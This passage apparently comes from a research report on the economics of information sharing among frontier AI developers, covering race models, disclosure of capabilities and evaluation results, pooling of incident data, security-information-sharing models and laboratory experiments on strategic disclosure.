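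With five teams, the danger is high whatever they know. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that crowding matters. Above a critical market size in their model, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can match people at most or all intellectual work.

The "know nothing" column is relevant to AI developers because, as Armstrong and colleagues point out, they know their resources but not how hard AI is or which approach will work, so they are effectively ignorant of their own capability. A developer that forecasts its own progress well loses this ignorance even if it shares nothing. In the two-team example, losing it accounts for 33 of the 42 percentage points of risk. Pooled forecasts could have the same effect, because each developer would learn from them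 how promising its own approach is.

### When the better team can lose

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. They have two states racing to build a dangerous technology such as advanced AI. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the probability that state 1 wins is

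1 / (1 + exp(−*m*(*k*₁ − *k*₂))),

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when it is 6 and 98% when it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, luck disappears and the model becomes Armstrong and colleagues'.

States are never safer knowing only their own capabilities than knowing nothing, whatever the value of *m*. Whether they should also know each other's capabilities depends on *m*. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9 and a µ of 1.44, disclosure lowers the risk of disaster when *m* is below about 6 and raises it when *m* is higher. At very low values of *m*, nobody cuts safety, because doing so barely improves the odds of winning.

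When two states know that their capabilities are close, they cut safety because a small lead could decide the race. If luck plays a larger part in who wins, cutting safety gains them less, and both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability become more careful more slowly. Most of the danger then comes from weak states that take large risks without knowing how far behind they are, and they win more often when luck matters more. Disclosure helps by showing these states that racing isn't worthwhile.

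Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with history. In the 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets were far ahead. The United States hurried to catch up. By 1961, when it learned of the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's four. They cite the 1957 launch of Sputnik as a disclosure that set off a close race. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and prompted no race with its rivals.

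The examples make both effects plausible but don't establish which is more common. The missile build-up also had less to do with secrecy than with a boast that nobody could check. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest the Soviet Union might have prevented it by credibly sharing its true capabilities. A developer's unverified forecast could cause the same trouble.

It is hard to say how decisive the AI race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness, *m*, to be low early on, when nobody knows what will work, and high when a technology improves on an existing one by known methods. OpenAI's accurate prediction of GPT-4's loss suggests that developers have some reliable methods, though lower loss doesn't guarantee a better product. Forecasting might also make the race more decisive. If a pooled forecast showed everyone that an approach would work, the outcome would depend less on luck and more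 on effort, which usually raises the risk in this model.

### Races in which rivals can respond

The teams in these models choose their level of safety only once, whereas real developers can watch each other and change course. After several heads of AI companies called for slower development, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* when two profit-seeking firms would hold back without a government making them.

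Each firm chooses a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which might represent the state of safety research, rises at a fixed speed *g* below 1. Whenever the leading firm's capability is above the threshold, a disaster may end both firms' profits. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at rate β with its rival's. The firms can race at full speed or stay level with the safety threshold.

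In the simplest case, disasters arrive at a constant rate λ whenever capability is above the threshold. Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 1/2, and each firm can see how capable the other is. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β) = 0.5, pacing can't last, because each firm would rather race even if its rival races too. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α = 1, pacing is an equilibrium and all-out racing isn't. Between 0.5 and 1, both are equilibria. Each firm holds back if it expects the other to match its behavior, and races if it expects the other to race regardless.

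Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm sees its rival's newest models only when they are deployed, after a lag of *L*. A firm that secretly races can build up a lead before its rival notices. Pacing fails below the lower cutoff and remains possible above the upper one, whatever the lag. Between the cutoffs, it is possible only if the lag is short enough.

With a discount rate of 3, the formula gives a maximum lag of 0.09 units of time when λ is 0.6 and 0.61 when λ is 0.9. For scale, a racing firm's profit would grow about sevenfold in one unit if its rival stood still. These numbers aren't calibrated to AI companies, but they show that firms can tolerate much more secrecy when they think disaster is more likely.

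Unlike in a one-round race, information makes restraint possible here, because each firm knows that its rival would soon notice if it stopped holding back. The model probably understates the temptation to race in secret, because it assumes that hidden AI systems earn nothing until they are deployed. In reality, developers use unreleased systems to speed up their own research. The model also assumes that hidden systems can't cause a disaster, although real ones might.

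*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a race in which firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped. In this model, a firm that has stopped loses more the longer its rival carries on, so a developer thinking of stopping first would want its rivals to find out quickly.

### Dead ends and half-finished ideas

Secrecy can also waste effort. *The Role of Information in Innovation and Competition* (Akcigit and Liu, 2016) models two firms choosing between a safe line of research and a risky one that may be a dead end. A firm that finds the dead end keeps quiet, because it benefits while its rival spends time and money repeating the failure. Firms also give up on the risky line too early. Akcigit and Liu propose a scheme that would reward firms for disclosing their findings promptly.

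For AI developers, a dead end might be a training method that stops improving with scale. A forecast can reveal one indirectly, because a developer that suddenly expects slower progress has probably learned that something doesn't work. If capabilities are advancing faster than safety research, though, the effort rivals waste on dead ends has the advantage of slowing the race. The argument for sharing is much stronger when a safety method has failed, because a rival that relies on the same method could cause a disaster that harms everyone.

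Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that learning from rivals can also slow firms down. Firms may deploy too early to gain the advantage of being first, or they may wait to learn from a rival's experiments. A firm can gain more by waiting when results spread more freely.

Competitors sometimes share ideas willingly. In *Conversations among Competitors* (2008), Stein models two rivals who take turns improving an idea, and neither can make the next improvement without hearing the other's last one. A rival who shares an idea gives up an advantage but may get a better idea back. The conversation continues as long as this chance is worth more than the advantage. If both knew which turn would be the last, whoever had that turn would keep the final idea. The other would then have no reason to share the one before it, and so on back to the first turn, so the conversation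 would never start.

Stein also finds that undeveloped ideas can spread far through a network of competitors, while valuable ones stay within small groups. Developers may similarly be willing to discuss the field's general direction but not to share a precise forecast based on a nearly finished model. A developer that shares a forecast can also expect a reply only if the other developer has something to add.

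### The dispute over internal results

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, recommend that developers test models for dangerous capabilities and report the results, but warn that reporting to competitors could backfire. A rival that sees the results before a model is released may rush out its own product. Dangerous capabilities tend to accompany general capability, so the results may also show the rival that it is falling behind, and it may sacrifice safety to catch up. They cite Emery-Xu and colleagues for this, but that paper's race model supports the warning only when the race is decisive and the rivals are close.

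Under one proposed compromise, developers would promptly tell each other about unexpected or important alignment problems, usually with only a rough outline of how the model was trained. They would report dangerous capabilities only when a model crossed a high threshold, and would withhold the details until deployment.

Bostrom (2017) makes a similar distinction in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He thinks openness about safety measures and goals is probably beneficial, but openness about source code, science and possibly capabilities could make the race closer, leaving the leader less time for precautions that slow it down. This differs from the concern that a rival will learn it is behind, because code and science also help the rival catch up. Sam McCandlish's roadmap argument for the cuts to METR's assessment was also about helping rivals catch up. A forecast alone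 would help them much less, though it could still show them that a goal is achievable.

Experimental evidence gives some support to the concern about laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to their opponents' latest moves. The experiment was a simplified game, and a company with lawyers, regulators and a reputation might behave differently. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model competing states and find that the laggard doesn't always take the risk. If it is not very capable, or if the two sides are only moderately hostile, it uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

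Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Shevlane's co-authors, used to believe that openness would intensify the race. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he says he now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever they are told, and that the Chinese government will find out what American companies are doing anyway. He notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He argues that secrecy would mainly keep information from the public and most outside scientists, leaving a few dozen people to decide whether the most powerful systems are safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that racing encourages secrecy, which makes public debate about the risks harder.

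Kokotajlo guessed that developers typically announced a new capability three to nine months after they first had it, and he expected the gap to grow. He proposes that once internal models reach certain benchmark scores, companies should publish their best internal results and their reasons for thinking the models are safe, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to the models. He accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner, but he expects 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to go into checking the safety arguments and studying the models.

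His claim that rivals are already racing as fast as they can is the weakest part of his argument. Disclosure can't make developers drop more precautions if they have already dropped every one that slows them down, but if some remain, the warning from Shevlane and colleagues applies. His comparison with Soviet spying fits governments better than companies, which probably know less about each other. METR's findings at Anthropic surprised several well-informed outsiders, so rivals may have learned something from them too.

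Secrecy can also make rivals race out of fear. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing to help build the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to make one. Disclosure will often reassure developers if they tend to overestimate hidden rivals, as the United States did in the 1950s, but it will make them feel further behind if they tend to underestimate those rivals. Todd found that company leaders were slightly optimistic in their forecasts, which is weak evidence that developers overestimate rivals, but those forecasts were about AI in general, not particular rivals.

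Transparency rules could go well beyond publishing results and require a developer that uses a new model internally to let rivals' researchers use it too. The developer would then gain less from automating its own research, and outsiders could find safety problems before the model's release. But developers that are behind could also use the model to catch up, which would make the race closer and might speed up the field at first. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a closer race means less safety when capabilities are public.

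### One-sided and mutual disclosure

How much a developer loses by disclosing depends on whether its rivals do the same. In the earlier two-team example with *e* = 1 and µ = 2, if one team has to announce its capability and safety level and stick to them, the other takes just enough risk to win whenever it can. This hurts only the announcing team. Its chance of winning falls from a half to a quarter and its expected payoff from 0.33 to 0.17, while the risk of disaster stays at 33%.

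If both teams reveal their capabilities before choosing their safety levels, each has an expected payoff of 0.29. Secrecy is better for them and for everyone else in this case, because disclosure raises the risk of disaster. But with *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, mutual disclosure raises each team's payoff from 0.33 to 0.44 and makes the race safer. Private and public interests agree throughout the model because, before the teams know their capabilities, each one's expected payoff is a fixed multiple of the chance of avoiding disaster. The teams therefore gain from mutual disclosure exactly when it reduces the risk of disaster.

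Racing developers that could sign a binding agreement early enough would want the same disclosure that the public would want, whereas firms in the market models could reject pooling even though society would benefit. With *e* = 0.5 and µ = 1, the teams would still want disclosure after each had learned its own capability, because every team would expect a higher payoff if all disclosed. The weakest team would gain the most.

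Sharing can also be part of a bargain between a leader and a laggard. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager study a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. The pact can hold without outside enforcement. But when technological leadership is very valuable, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small.

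## Models of sharing incident data and risk estimates

The market and race models deal with news about demand, costs or progress, but information about risk is different. If a developer warns its rivals that agents can break out of a certain kind of test environment, the rivals can fix their own environments, but this doesn't make their products more attractive. The developer also has a reason to want the fixes made, because an accident at one company can turn customers and regulators against all of them. However, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) observes that the developer that reports an incident bears the downsides, such as bad publicity, while everyone who learns from the report benefits.

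### What pooling does for rare events

Suppose a developer runs 300 trials and sees no incident. If every trial has the same independent chance *p* of an incident, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. This drops below 5% once *p* passes about 1%, so the 95% upper bound on the incident rate is about 1%. According to *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, a bound of 10% requires 29 trials without an incident, 1% requires 299 and 0.1% requires 2,995. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a good approximation of the bound. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends this shortcut for drug trials in which nobody suffered a suspected side effect.

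If five developers each run 300 clean trials, the 1,500 trials together give an upper bound on the incident rate of about 0.2%. Pooling also makes each developer more likely to learn of a problem. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a single developer has a 26% chance of seeing at least one incident in its 300 trials, but there is a 78% chance that at least one of the five sees an incident and could warn the others.

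For very rare harms, a single report of a harmful output is far more informative than a clean record. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how well different test results distinguish a given rate of harm from half that rate. In a test of 520 prompts, a clean result is 1.4 times as informative as a single harmful output if the rate is 1%, but a single harmful output is about 26 times as informative as a clean result if the rate is 0.01%. Developers therefore have the most reason to hide the reports that are most useful for estimating the gravest risks.

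The gain from pooling shrinks if the developers' systems differ. One simple way to allow for this is to count each of the other developers' trials as a fraction of one's own:

| Weight on each of the other developers' 1,200 trials | 95% upper bound on one's own rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20% |
| 1/2 | 0.33% |
| 1/10 | 0.71% |
| 0 | 0.99% |

The right weight is a matter of judgement. If we don't assume that the systems are alike, 1,500 trials without an incident show only that the *average* rate is below about 0.2%. One developer could still have a rate of 1% if the other four had rates of zero.

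Common definitions matter as much as systems for sharing data. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results from developers' evaluations. OpenAI's result comes from repeated attempts at one task. Anthropic counts tasks, with 30 attempts at each. In its Gemini report, Google counts a challenge as solved if any of 5 to 30 attempts succeeds. A success rate of 0.1% per attempt becomes about 3% per task over 30 attempts, so developers can't simply add these counts together.

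Missing reports are a bigger problem, because they bias the estimate. If developers report half of their incidents, the pooled rate is half the true rate, and adding more developers only makes people more confident in the wrong number. If developers report a fifth of their incidents, 1,500 trials with no reported incident give an upper bound of 1% on the incident rate, no better than 300 fully reported trials with none. Someone who assumes full reporting will calculate 0.2%. If only developers with clean records join, the pool will show no incidents, whatever the true rate is.

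According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators advise companies not to estimate how common a side effect is from voluntary reports. Even honest AI developers will under-report incidents, because they can overlook one for months, as Anthropic did.

### Why risk estimates are harder to pool

Developers could share their estimates of risk instead of the underlying records. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 experts to describe the difficulties of making such estimates. The workshop focused on AI-enabled cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and some ways of losing control of AI. A risk model for such a threat typically traces the steps from a hazard to the harm and gives each step a probability.

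Most current models treat these probabilities as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection. Safeguards have the same problem. If two safeguards each fail 1% of the time, both fail together 0.01% of the time if their failures are independent. Without that assumption, the limits that *R-BED* uses put the chance of both failing anywhere from zero to 1%. Two developers with identical evidence could therefore publish estimates a hundredfold apart, and a reader who saw only the final numbers wouldn't know why.

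Participants at the workshop wanted several models of each risk instead of a single official one. If models with different assumptions give similar results, people can be more confident in those results. Where the results differ, comparing the models shows which assumptions matter. Two models may also identify the same safety measure as the most helpful even when their estimates of total damage are far apart.

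Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted well in the past. AI risk models have no track record, because the catastrophes they describe haven't happened and near misses are poorly documented. Many also cover only some of the ways a harm could occur, so their estimates are closer to lower bounds, and averaging them doesn't account for the missing scenarios. Incident records would help build a track record, so sharing them is more basic than sharing risk estimates.

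### A model in which nobody shares

The main economic models of sharing risk information come from computer security. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) notes that incentives in AI safety can have a similar structure.

*Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models two firms that each want to minimise their security spending plus their expected loss from a breach. If one firm shares a fraction of its security information, the other benefits from the same fraction of the first firm's spending. The firms announce how much they will share before they decide how much to spend.

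In the simplest version, a dollar's worth of shared information protects a firm as well as a dollar of its own spending. In one of Gordon and colleagues' examples, the chance of a breach is 0.5/(*z*/2 + 1)², where *z* is a firm's own spending plus the value of the information it receives, and a breach costs either firm 432. A firm on its own spends 10, which leaves a 1.4% chance of a breach and an expected loss of 6, for a total cost of 16. If both firms share half of their information, each spends 6.67 and receives the equivalent of 3.33. Each firm is as secure as before, but its total cost falls to 12.67.

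| A firm's total cost | Other firm shares half | Other firm shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Firm shares half | 12.67 | 16 |
| Firm shares nothing | 11 | 16 |

When one firm shares, the other can spend less, so the first has less to receive in return. If the first firm stops sharing, the other goes back to spending 10, and the first benefits from half of that without sharing anything itself. Gordon and colleagues conclude that neither firm will share unless somebody changes the incentives. This conclusion is slightly fragile because, as the right-hand column shows, a firm loses nothing by sharing when its partner does not share. But any small cost, such as having a lawyer check the report, would be enough to stop it from sharing.

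An organisation that could force the firms to share would solve only part of the problem, because each firm would still ignore how its spending benefits the other. In this example, the firms would do best if each spent 7.8, which would bring the total cost down to 12.4.

Sharing lowers costs in this model, but it doesn't always improve security. In another of Gordon and colleagues' examples, a firm that receives information cuts its own security spending so much that the chance of a breach rises from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm is still better off, because it saves more than it expects to lose from the added risk. This is a serious limitation for AI, because the model counts only the firms' own losses, and much of the harm from an AI accident could fall on other people.

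Gordon and colleagues propose charging each firm for the other's actual losses. Each firm would also receive a fixed subsidy equal to the other's average losses if both behaved ideally. Each would then want to minimise the total cost to both. The organisation running the scheme would need to verify losses and know how spending affects the chance of a breach. It could not realistically do either for an AI catastrophe, and no developer could pay for the losses from a large one.

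### A model in which competition encourages sharing

*The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) adds customers to the model. Two firms choose how much to spend on security and how much information to share, then set their prices. Shared information could leak and scare away some of the sharer's customers. Sharing also reassures the rival's customers, who expect the rival to be better protected.

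Sharing information that helps a rival's sales also benefits the firm that shares it, because the rival then raises its price, as in the models where firms share demand forecasts and compete on price. The effect is stronger when the products are closer substitutes, so firms in more competitive markets share more.

Suppose a firm's sales fall by 1 for each unit increase in its own price and rise by *b* for each unit increase in its rival's price. If the firm shares a fraction *s* of its information and the rival shares a fraction *r*, leaks reduce the firm's sales by *s*² − *r*²/2. If the firm shared everything, that would add 0.5 to the rival's sales. With security spending fixed, each firm shares 7% of its information under Gal-Or and Ghose's formula when *b* is 0.5, and 15% when *b* is 0.9. The best level for society would be more than 50%.

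Sharing and security spending also reinforce each other in this model. A firm that spends more on security has more useful information to share, and when one firm shares or spends more, the other does more of both, as long as the first firm's spending doesn't draw away too many of its customers. Gal-Or and Ghose find that an industry body maximising the firms' joint profits would choose more sharing than the firms would on their own, but less than is best for society, because it would ignore the gain to customers. They add that the body must not let its members coordinate prices.

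The firms' willingness to share depends on the information raising demand for the rival's product without greatly lowering the rival's cost per sale. If it lowers that cost, the rival may cut its prices, and the free-riding in Gordon and colleagues' model can return. If it lowers demand for the rival's product, neither firm shares anything. A published report of an AI accident could easily lower demand by making customers nervous about AI in general. A confidential warning between developers probably wouldn't, but it also wouldn't reassure customers unless they knew the developers were cooperating.

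### When a rival's accident hurts everyone

Gordon and colleagues assume that a breach at one firm doesn't affect the other's profits. They recognise that a firm would have an obvious reason not to share if it gained from its rival's breaches, and they set that case aside to look for subtler obstacles. Among AI developers, a breach at one could raise or lower another's profits, and a small extension of the model shows how much this matters.

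In another of their examples, the chance of a breach is 1/((*x* + 1)(*y* + 1)), where *x* is a firm's own spending and *y* is the information it receives. Suppose the same formula gives a developer's chance of an accident, and an accident costs it 100. If it receives no information, it minimizes its expected total cost by spending 9, which leaves a 10% chance of an accident and an expected total cost of 19. If a rival gives it information worth 3, it spends 4, its chance of an accident falls to 5% and its expected total cost falls to 9.

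If the accident would also cost the rival 20, through lost customers and stricter regulation, then sharing saves the rival 5% of 20, which is 1, and saves the other developer 10. The rival will share only if sharing costs it less than 1, although the two companies together gain as long as the cost is below 11. If an accident also does 100 of harm to outsiders, the total benefit of sharing, including to them, rises to 16. If customers would instead switch to the rival after an accident, the rival would lose by giving a warning.

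In this extension, a developer has some reason to share even with a competitor that shares nothing in return. That reason disappears if shared information replaces spending on precautions dollar for dollar, as in Gordon and colleagues' simplest version, because a developer that received a warning would then cut its own precautions until its risk returned to its original level.

### How protections change the calculation

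Like a forecast, an incident report can expose a developer to lawsuits, worry its investors, prompt a regulator to investigate, or help attackers. Gal-Or and Ghose describe how a hacker intercepted documents from CERT, a centre that collects security reports, and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software. Help to attackers is a loss to society, but some of the other harms to the developer are not. A fine moves money from one party to another, and customers who leave an unsafe developer may be making a sensible choice.

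**Safe harbours** reduce the legal penalties developers face when they report incidents. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes them as conditional protection for organisations that find a violation through systematic auditing, disclose it promptly and correct it, with exclusions for some serious or bad-faith cases. Suppose the penalty for an incident is 10, and a hidden incident has a 20% chance of being discovered. The expected penalty for hiding it is then 2. If reporting also brings the developer a benefit of 1, as in the example above, it will report once the penalty for a reported incident is below 3. The safe harbour therefore doesn't have to remove the whole penalty, and it can offer a smaller reduction if inspectors get better at finding hidden incidents. A very generous safe harbour could make developers less careful about preventing incidents, which is a good reason to require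 them to correct the problem.

These conditions suit incidents better than forecasts. Participants at Jackson and colleagues' workshop asked what would protect someone who discloses a possible harm before there is any way to prevent it. A developer in that position can't yet correct anything, so a safe harbour for risk estimates would need different conditions, perhaps a plan with dates for dealing with the risk.

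**Anonymity** reduces the damage to a developer's reputation from sharing incidents. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a neutral third party collect incidents under non-disclosure agreements and remove identifying details. The workshop's participants also wanted a body independent of government and industry. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that insurers could pool incident data, and calls anonymising and aggregating it "an eminently solvable engineering problem". That may be true for the thousands of businesses that use AI, but it is doubtful for the handful of frontier developers, because rivals could often identify them from the technical details. Removing those details also makes it harder to tell whether two incidents are comparable, or whether two reports describe the same incident.

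**Reciprocity** removes the benefit of staying silent by giving information only to firms that share it. In Gordon and colleagues' model, when one firm shares, the other loses 16 instead of 11 by staying silent, so it prefers to share too. But it is still an equilibrium for both to stay silent, as in Kirby's exclusive pools. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests a rule of this kind, which would tie the benefits of membership to reporting requirements. Such a rule is hard to enforce because a developer that reports nothing may have had no incidents. The threat of exclusion is also weak when a silent developer's accidents would hurt the members, because they would want to warn it anyway.

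**Tiered access** limits leaks by giving different audiences different levels of detail. The workshop's participants favoured sharing the general findings of risk models widely while keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies. Some thought a risk model's structure would often be more useful to others than its exact numbers, and less sensitive. Incident data could be shared in a similar way, because pooling incident rates requires the number of trials, the number of incidents and a common definition of an incident, but not instructions for repeating an attack. The people fixing the weakness need the technical details, so tiers help most when the trusted recipients include them.

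### How strongly the models predict under-provision

Gordon and colleagues predict no sharing, and Gal-Or and Ghose predict some sharing but less than would be best for society. Firms' willingness to share capability forecasts, however, depended on whether they competed on quantity or price. The case that developers share too little is therefore stronger for risk information than for capability forecasts, and it fits the patchy participation in early cyber-threat exchanges.

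The prediction that firms share nothing is probably too strong for frontier developers, because they have reason to fear each other's accidents. They are likely to be most willing to pass on a confidential warning that rivals can act on quickly, and least willing to release a detailed account of a serious incident that could end up in court. Nobody has fitted either model to AI companies, so the models support a prediction that developers share too little, but not an estimate of how far they fall short. Both models deal with security information in general, so they only indirectly support the claim that developers share too few risk *estimates*.

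## Experiments on sharing between competitors and on pooled forecasts

The market models assume that firms work out their best strategy and follow it. Economists have tested this by paying students to run imaginary firms. The students see private information, decide whether to share it, and then compete. They mostly shared information when that was the best strategy in the models, but they also shared a lot that they should have kept private under the same models. Forecasting tournaments instead test how much more accurate forecasts become when people combine them.

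### Agreeing to share in advance

Cason's *The impact of information sharing opportunities on market outcomes* reports on 15 laboratory sessions in which two firms set prices. One firm would have perfect information about demand in some markets, and about a cost that both firms faced in others. The firms chose whether to share information before anyone had learned anything. Their products were either substitutes, like two rival chatbots, or complements, like chips and the software that runs on them.

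The theory predicts that firms selling substitutes will share news about demand and conceal news about costs, and that firms selling complements will do the opposite. Cason did not expect undergraduates to work this out, and doubted that managers could either. He wanted to know whether subjects would learn to make the predicted choices by trial and error, and his results suggest that simple learning rules can lead people to them. The subjects faced a new rival each period, so they had little chance to build trust or retaliate.

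Frontier developers face the same few rivals year after year. Cason and Mason (1999), in *Information Sharing and Tacit Collusion in Laboratory Duopoly Markets*, studied 45 two-seller markets with repeated rounds, in which the sellers chose output and were unsure about demand. Sellers generally shared their information when they could. Models with only one round predict that sellers of substitutes who compete on quantity will withhold it.

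Cason and Mason think the likely explanation is risk aversion, because the sellers wanted to reduce their uncertainty about demand. A developer that has to commit to a data centre years in advance might likewise accept a slightly lower average profit for a smaller chance of a ruinous mistake. Some sellers also withheld information to punish rivals who would not collude.

### Deciding after seeing the news

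A developer deciding whether to release a finished forecast knows whether the news is good or bad. Jansen and Pollak (2015), in *Strategic Disclosure of Demand Information by Duopolists*, tested a similar choice with 210 students playing competing firms, who earned an average of about €21 for two hours. Demand was either low or high. Each firm had a known chance of learning which it was, and a firm that learned could reveal it or stay silent. Firms could not lie about demand, but a firm might be silent because it had learned nothing. The main part lasted 50 rounds, and rivals changed frequently.

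Firms that compete on quantity should reveal low demand and hide high demand, because a pessimistic rival produces less. Firms that compete on price should do the reverse, because an optimistic rival charges more. The table shows how often informed subjects revealed low demand and how often they revealed high demand.

| Market | Low demand, predicted | Low demand, observed | High demand, predicted | High demand, observed |
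|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantities, identical products, one firm can be informed | 100% | 98% | 0% | 46% |
| Quantities, identical products, both usually informed | 100% | 86% | 0% | 56% |
| Quantities, distinct products, one firm can be informed | 100% | 82% | 0% | 14% |
| Prices, distinct products, one firm can be informed | 0% | 39% | 100% | 95% |
| Prices, distinct products, both usually informed | 0% | 42% | 100% | 85% |

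The results in every row go in the predicted direction, but many subjects revealed news they were predicted to hide. In a final round, Jansen and Pollak asked subjects to choose a complete strategy before seeing any news. Of the 90 subjects in quantity markets with evenly balanced demand, 42 chose the predicted strategy and 39 chose to reveal everything. Of the 45 in price markets, 28 chose the predicted strategy and 14 chose to reveal everything. Jansen and Pollak suggest that some subjects may have missed the strategic value of silence, felt that silence was a kind of lie, or wanted to remove uncertainty about what their rival would do.

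Hiding news also earned them very little. In the first market in the table, an informed firm should gain about 5 euro cents a round by revealing low demand, but less than 1 cent by hiding high demand. The informed firm has a 90% chance of learning demand and reveals it when it is low, so a rival who hears nothing should think there is a 91% chance that demand is high. A firm therefore gains little by keeping a forecast secret if its rivals can guess the forecast from its silence.

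The size of the stakes seems to have mattered in an earlier experiment too. Ackert, Church and Sankar (1998), in *Voluntary Disclosure under Imperfect Competition*, paired 96 students, nearly all studying business or economics. In each pair, a "manager" might learn the cost of production, and an "opponent" could learn it only from the manager. Each pair chose quantities, and the experimenters reshuffled the pairs in each of 16 rounds. The students earned about $25 each for 90 minutes.

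In half of the sessions, both firms had the same cost, which was equally likely to be 2, 4 or 6 units of the experiment's currency. Because a high cost applies to both firms, the manager should reveal it to make the opponent cut production, but should withhold a cost of 2. Ackert and colleagues give formulas for each player's best output, which can be used to calculate how much the manager gains by revealing each cost.

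| Chance that the manager is informed | Cost | Manager's gain from revealing it | Managers who should reveal | Observed rate of revealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | −6 cents | None | 57% |
| 90% | 4 | 16 cents | All | 75% |
| 90% | 6 | 32 cents | All | 100% |
| 70% | 2 | −14 cents | None | 16% |
| 70% | 4 | 10 cents | All | 60% |
| 70% | 6 | 27 cents | All | 92% |

The disclosure rate rises with the manager's gain across all six rows. Each row covers only eight managers, so this could be partly luck, but it suggests that people follow the theory more closely when mistakes cost more. A developer deciding whether to publish a forecast has far more than 32 cents at stake and can pay people to think about the decision. The students' generosity therefore may not mean that companies will share more than the models predict.

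### News about oneself

Opponents in those sessions reacted roughly as they should. They produced about 0.7 units more when they learned that the cost was 2 than when the manager revealed nothing, and 0.5 units less when they learned that it was 6.

In the other half of the sessions, the uncertain cost applied only to the manager. Managers should reveal a cost of 2 or 4, to warn the opponent that they will produce a lot, and hide a cost of 6. Their actual choices showed no clear pattern. When managers had a 90% chance of being informed, they revealed a cost of 2 only 34% of the time and a cost of 6 44% of the time. Opponents did not react significantly to what they heard. If managers noticed this, they had little reason to care what they revealed.

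Jansen and Pollak found a similar mistake. In one of their markets, demand was low 90% of the time, and one firm had only a 30% chance of learning the level of demand. Its rival would normally expect it to be uninformed and pessimistic, and so to produce little. If the firm learned that demand was high, it should reveal this, because the rival would then expect tougher competition and cut its own output. Subjects in this position revealed high demand 37% of the time and low demand 94% of the time, whereas the theory predicts 100% and 0%.

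In both experiments, people appeared to understand what a rival could learn about the market from their news, but not what the rival could learn about them. For firms that compete on quantity, the experiments support the prediction that AI developers will keep quiet about the general trend, but not the prediction that they will announce their own strengths. However, companies employ people to manage how rivals and customers see them, so the result on announcing strengths may be the one that carries over least well from students to firms.

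### Silence from a firm that must know something

Rivals can be fairly sure that a frontier developer has forecasts of its next model. If they could verify those forecasts, then in theory they would be suspicious of any developer that stayed silent, and this should lead every developer to disclose.

Ackert and colleagues tested this by telling both players that the manager always knew the cost. If both firms had the same cost, the opponent should infer from a manager's silence that the cost was 2. A manager with a cost of 6 would then lose about 36 cents by staying silent. Yet managers revealed the cost only 53% of the time when it was 6, 35% when it was 4 and 28% when it was 2. Overall they disclosed less than managers who might not have known the cost, which surprised Ackert and colleagues.

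In other experiments, participants have come closer to full disclosure. Jansen and Pollak cite two that support the theory when the people receiving the information get enough feedback to learn what silence means. Feedback on AI forecasts is slow, because a forecast about 2028 can't be checked until 2028, and outsiders may never see what a developer privately expected. So it would be unwise to count on suspicion of silent companies to make them disclose their forecasts.

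### Signs of collusion

Clarke warned that firms which pool their forecasts may be preparing to collude. Laboratory evidence gives this warning only limited support. In Jansen and Pollak's experimental markets for identical products, two firms that colluded perfectly would each have produced 60 units when demand was low and 75 when it was high, while competing firms should have produced 80 and 100. When both subjects knew demand, their average output was close to the competitive level, at 78 to 85 units when demand was low and 100 to 110 when it was high. But Jansen and Pollak kept changing the pairs to prevent collusion, so the result is only weak evidence about long-standing rivals.

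Cason saw collusive pricing in one of his four kinds of market, where costs were uncertain, the products were complements and the firms had shared information. Firms that sell complements collude by *lowering* their prices, because a lower price for one product raises sales of the other. Customers gain from this sort of collusion, so it doesn't worry competition authorities. In markets for substitutes, which are more like the market for AI models, average prices were closer to the competitive prediction.

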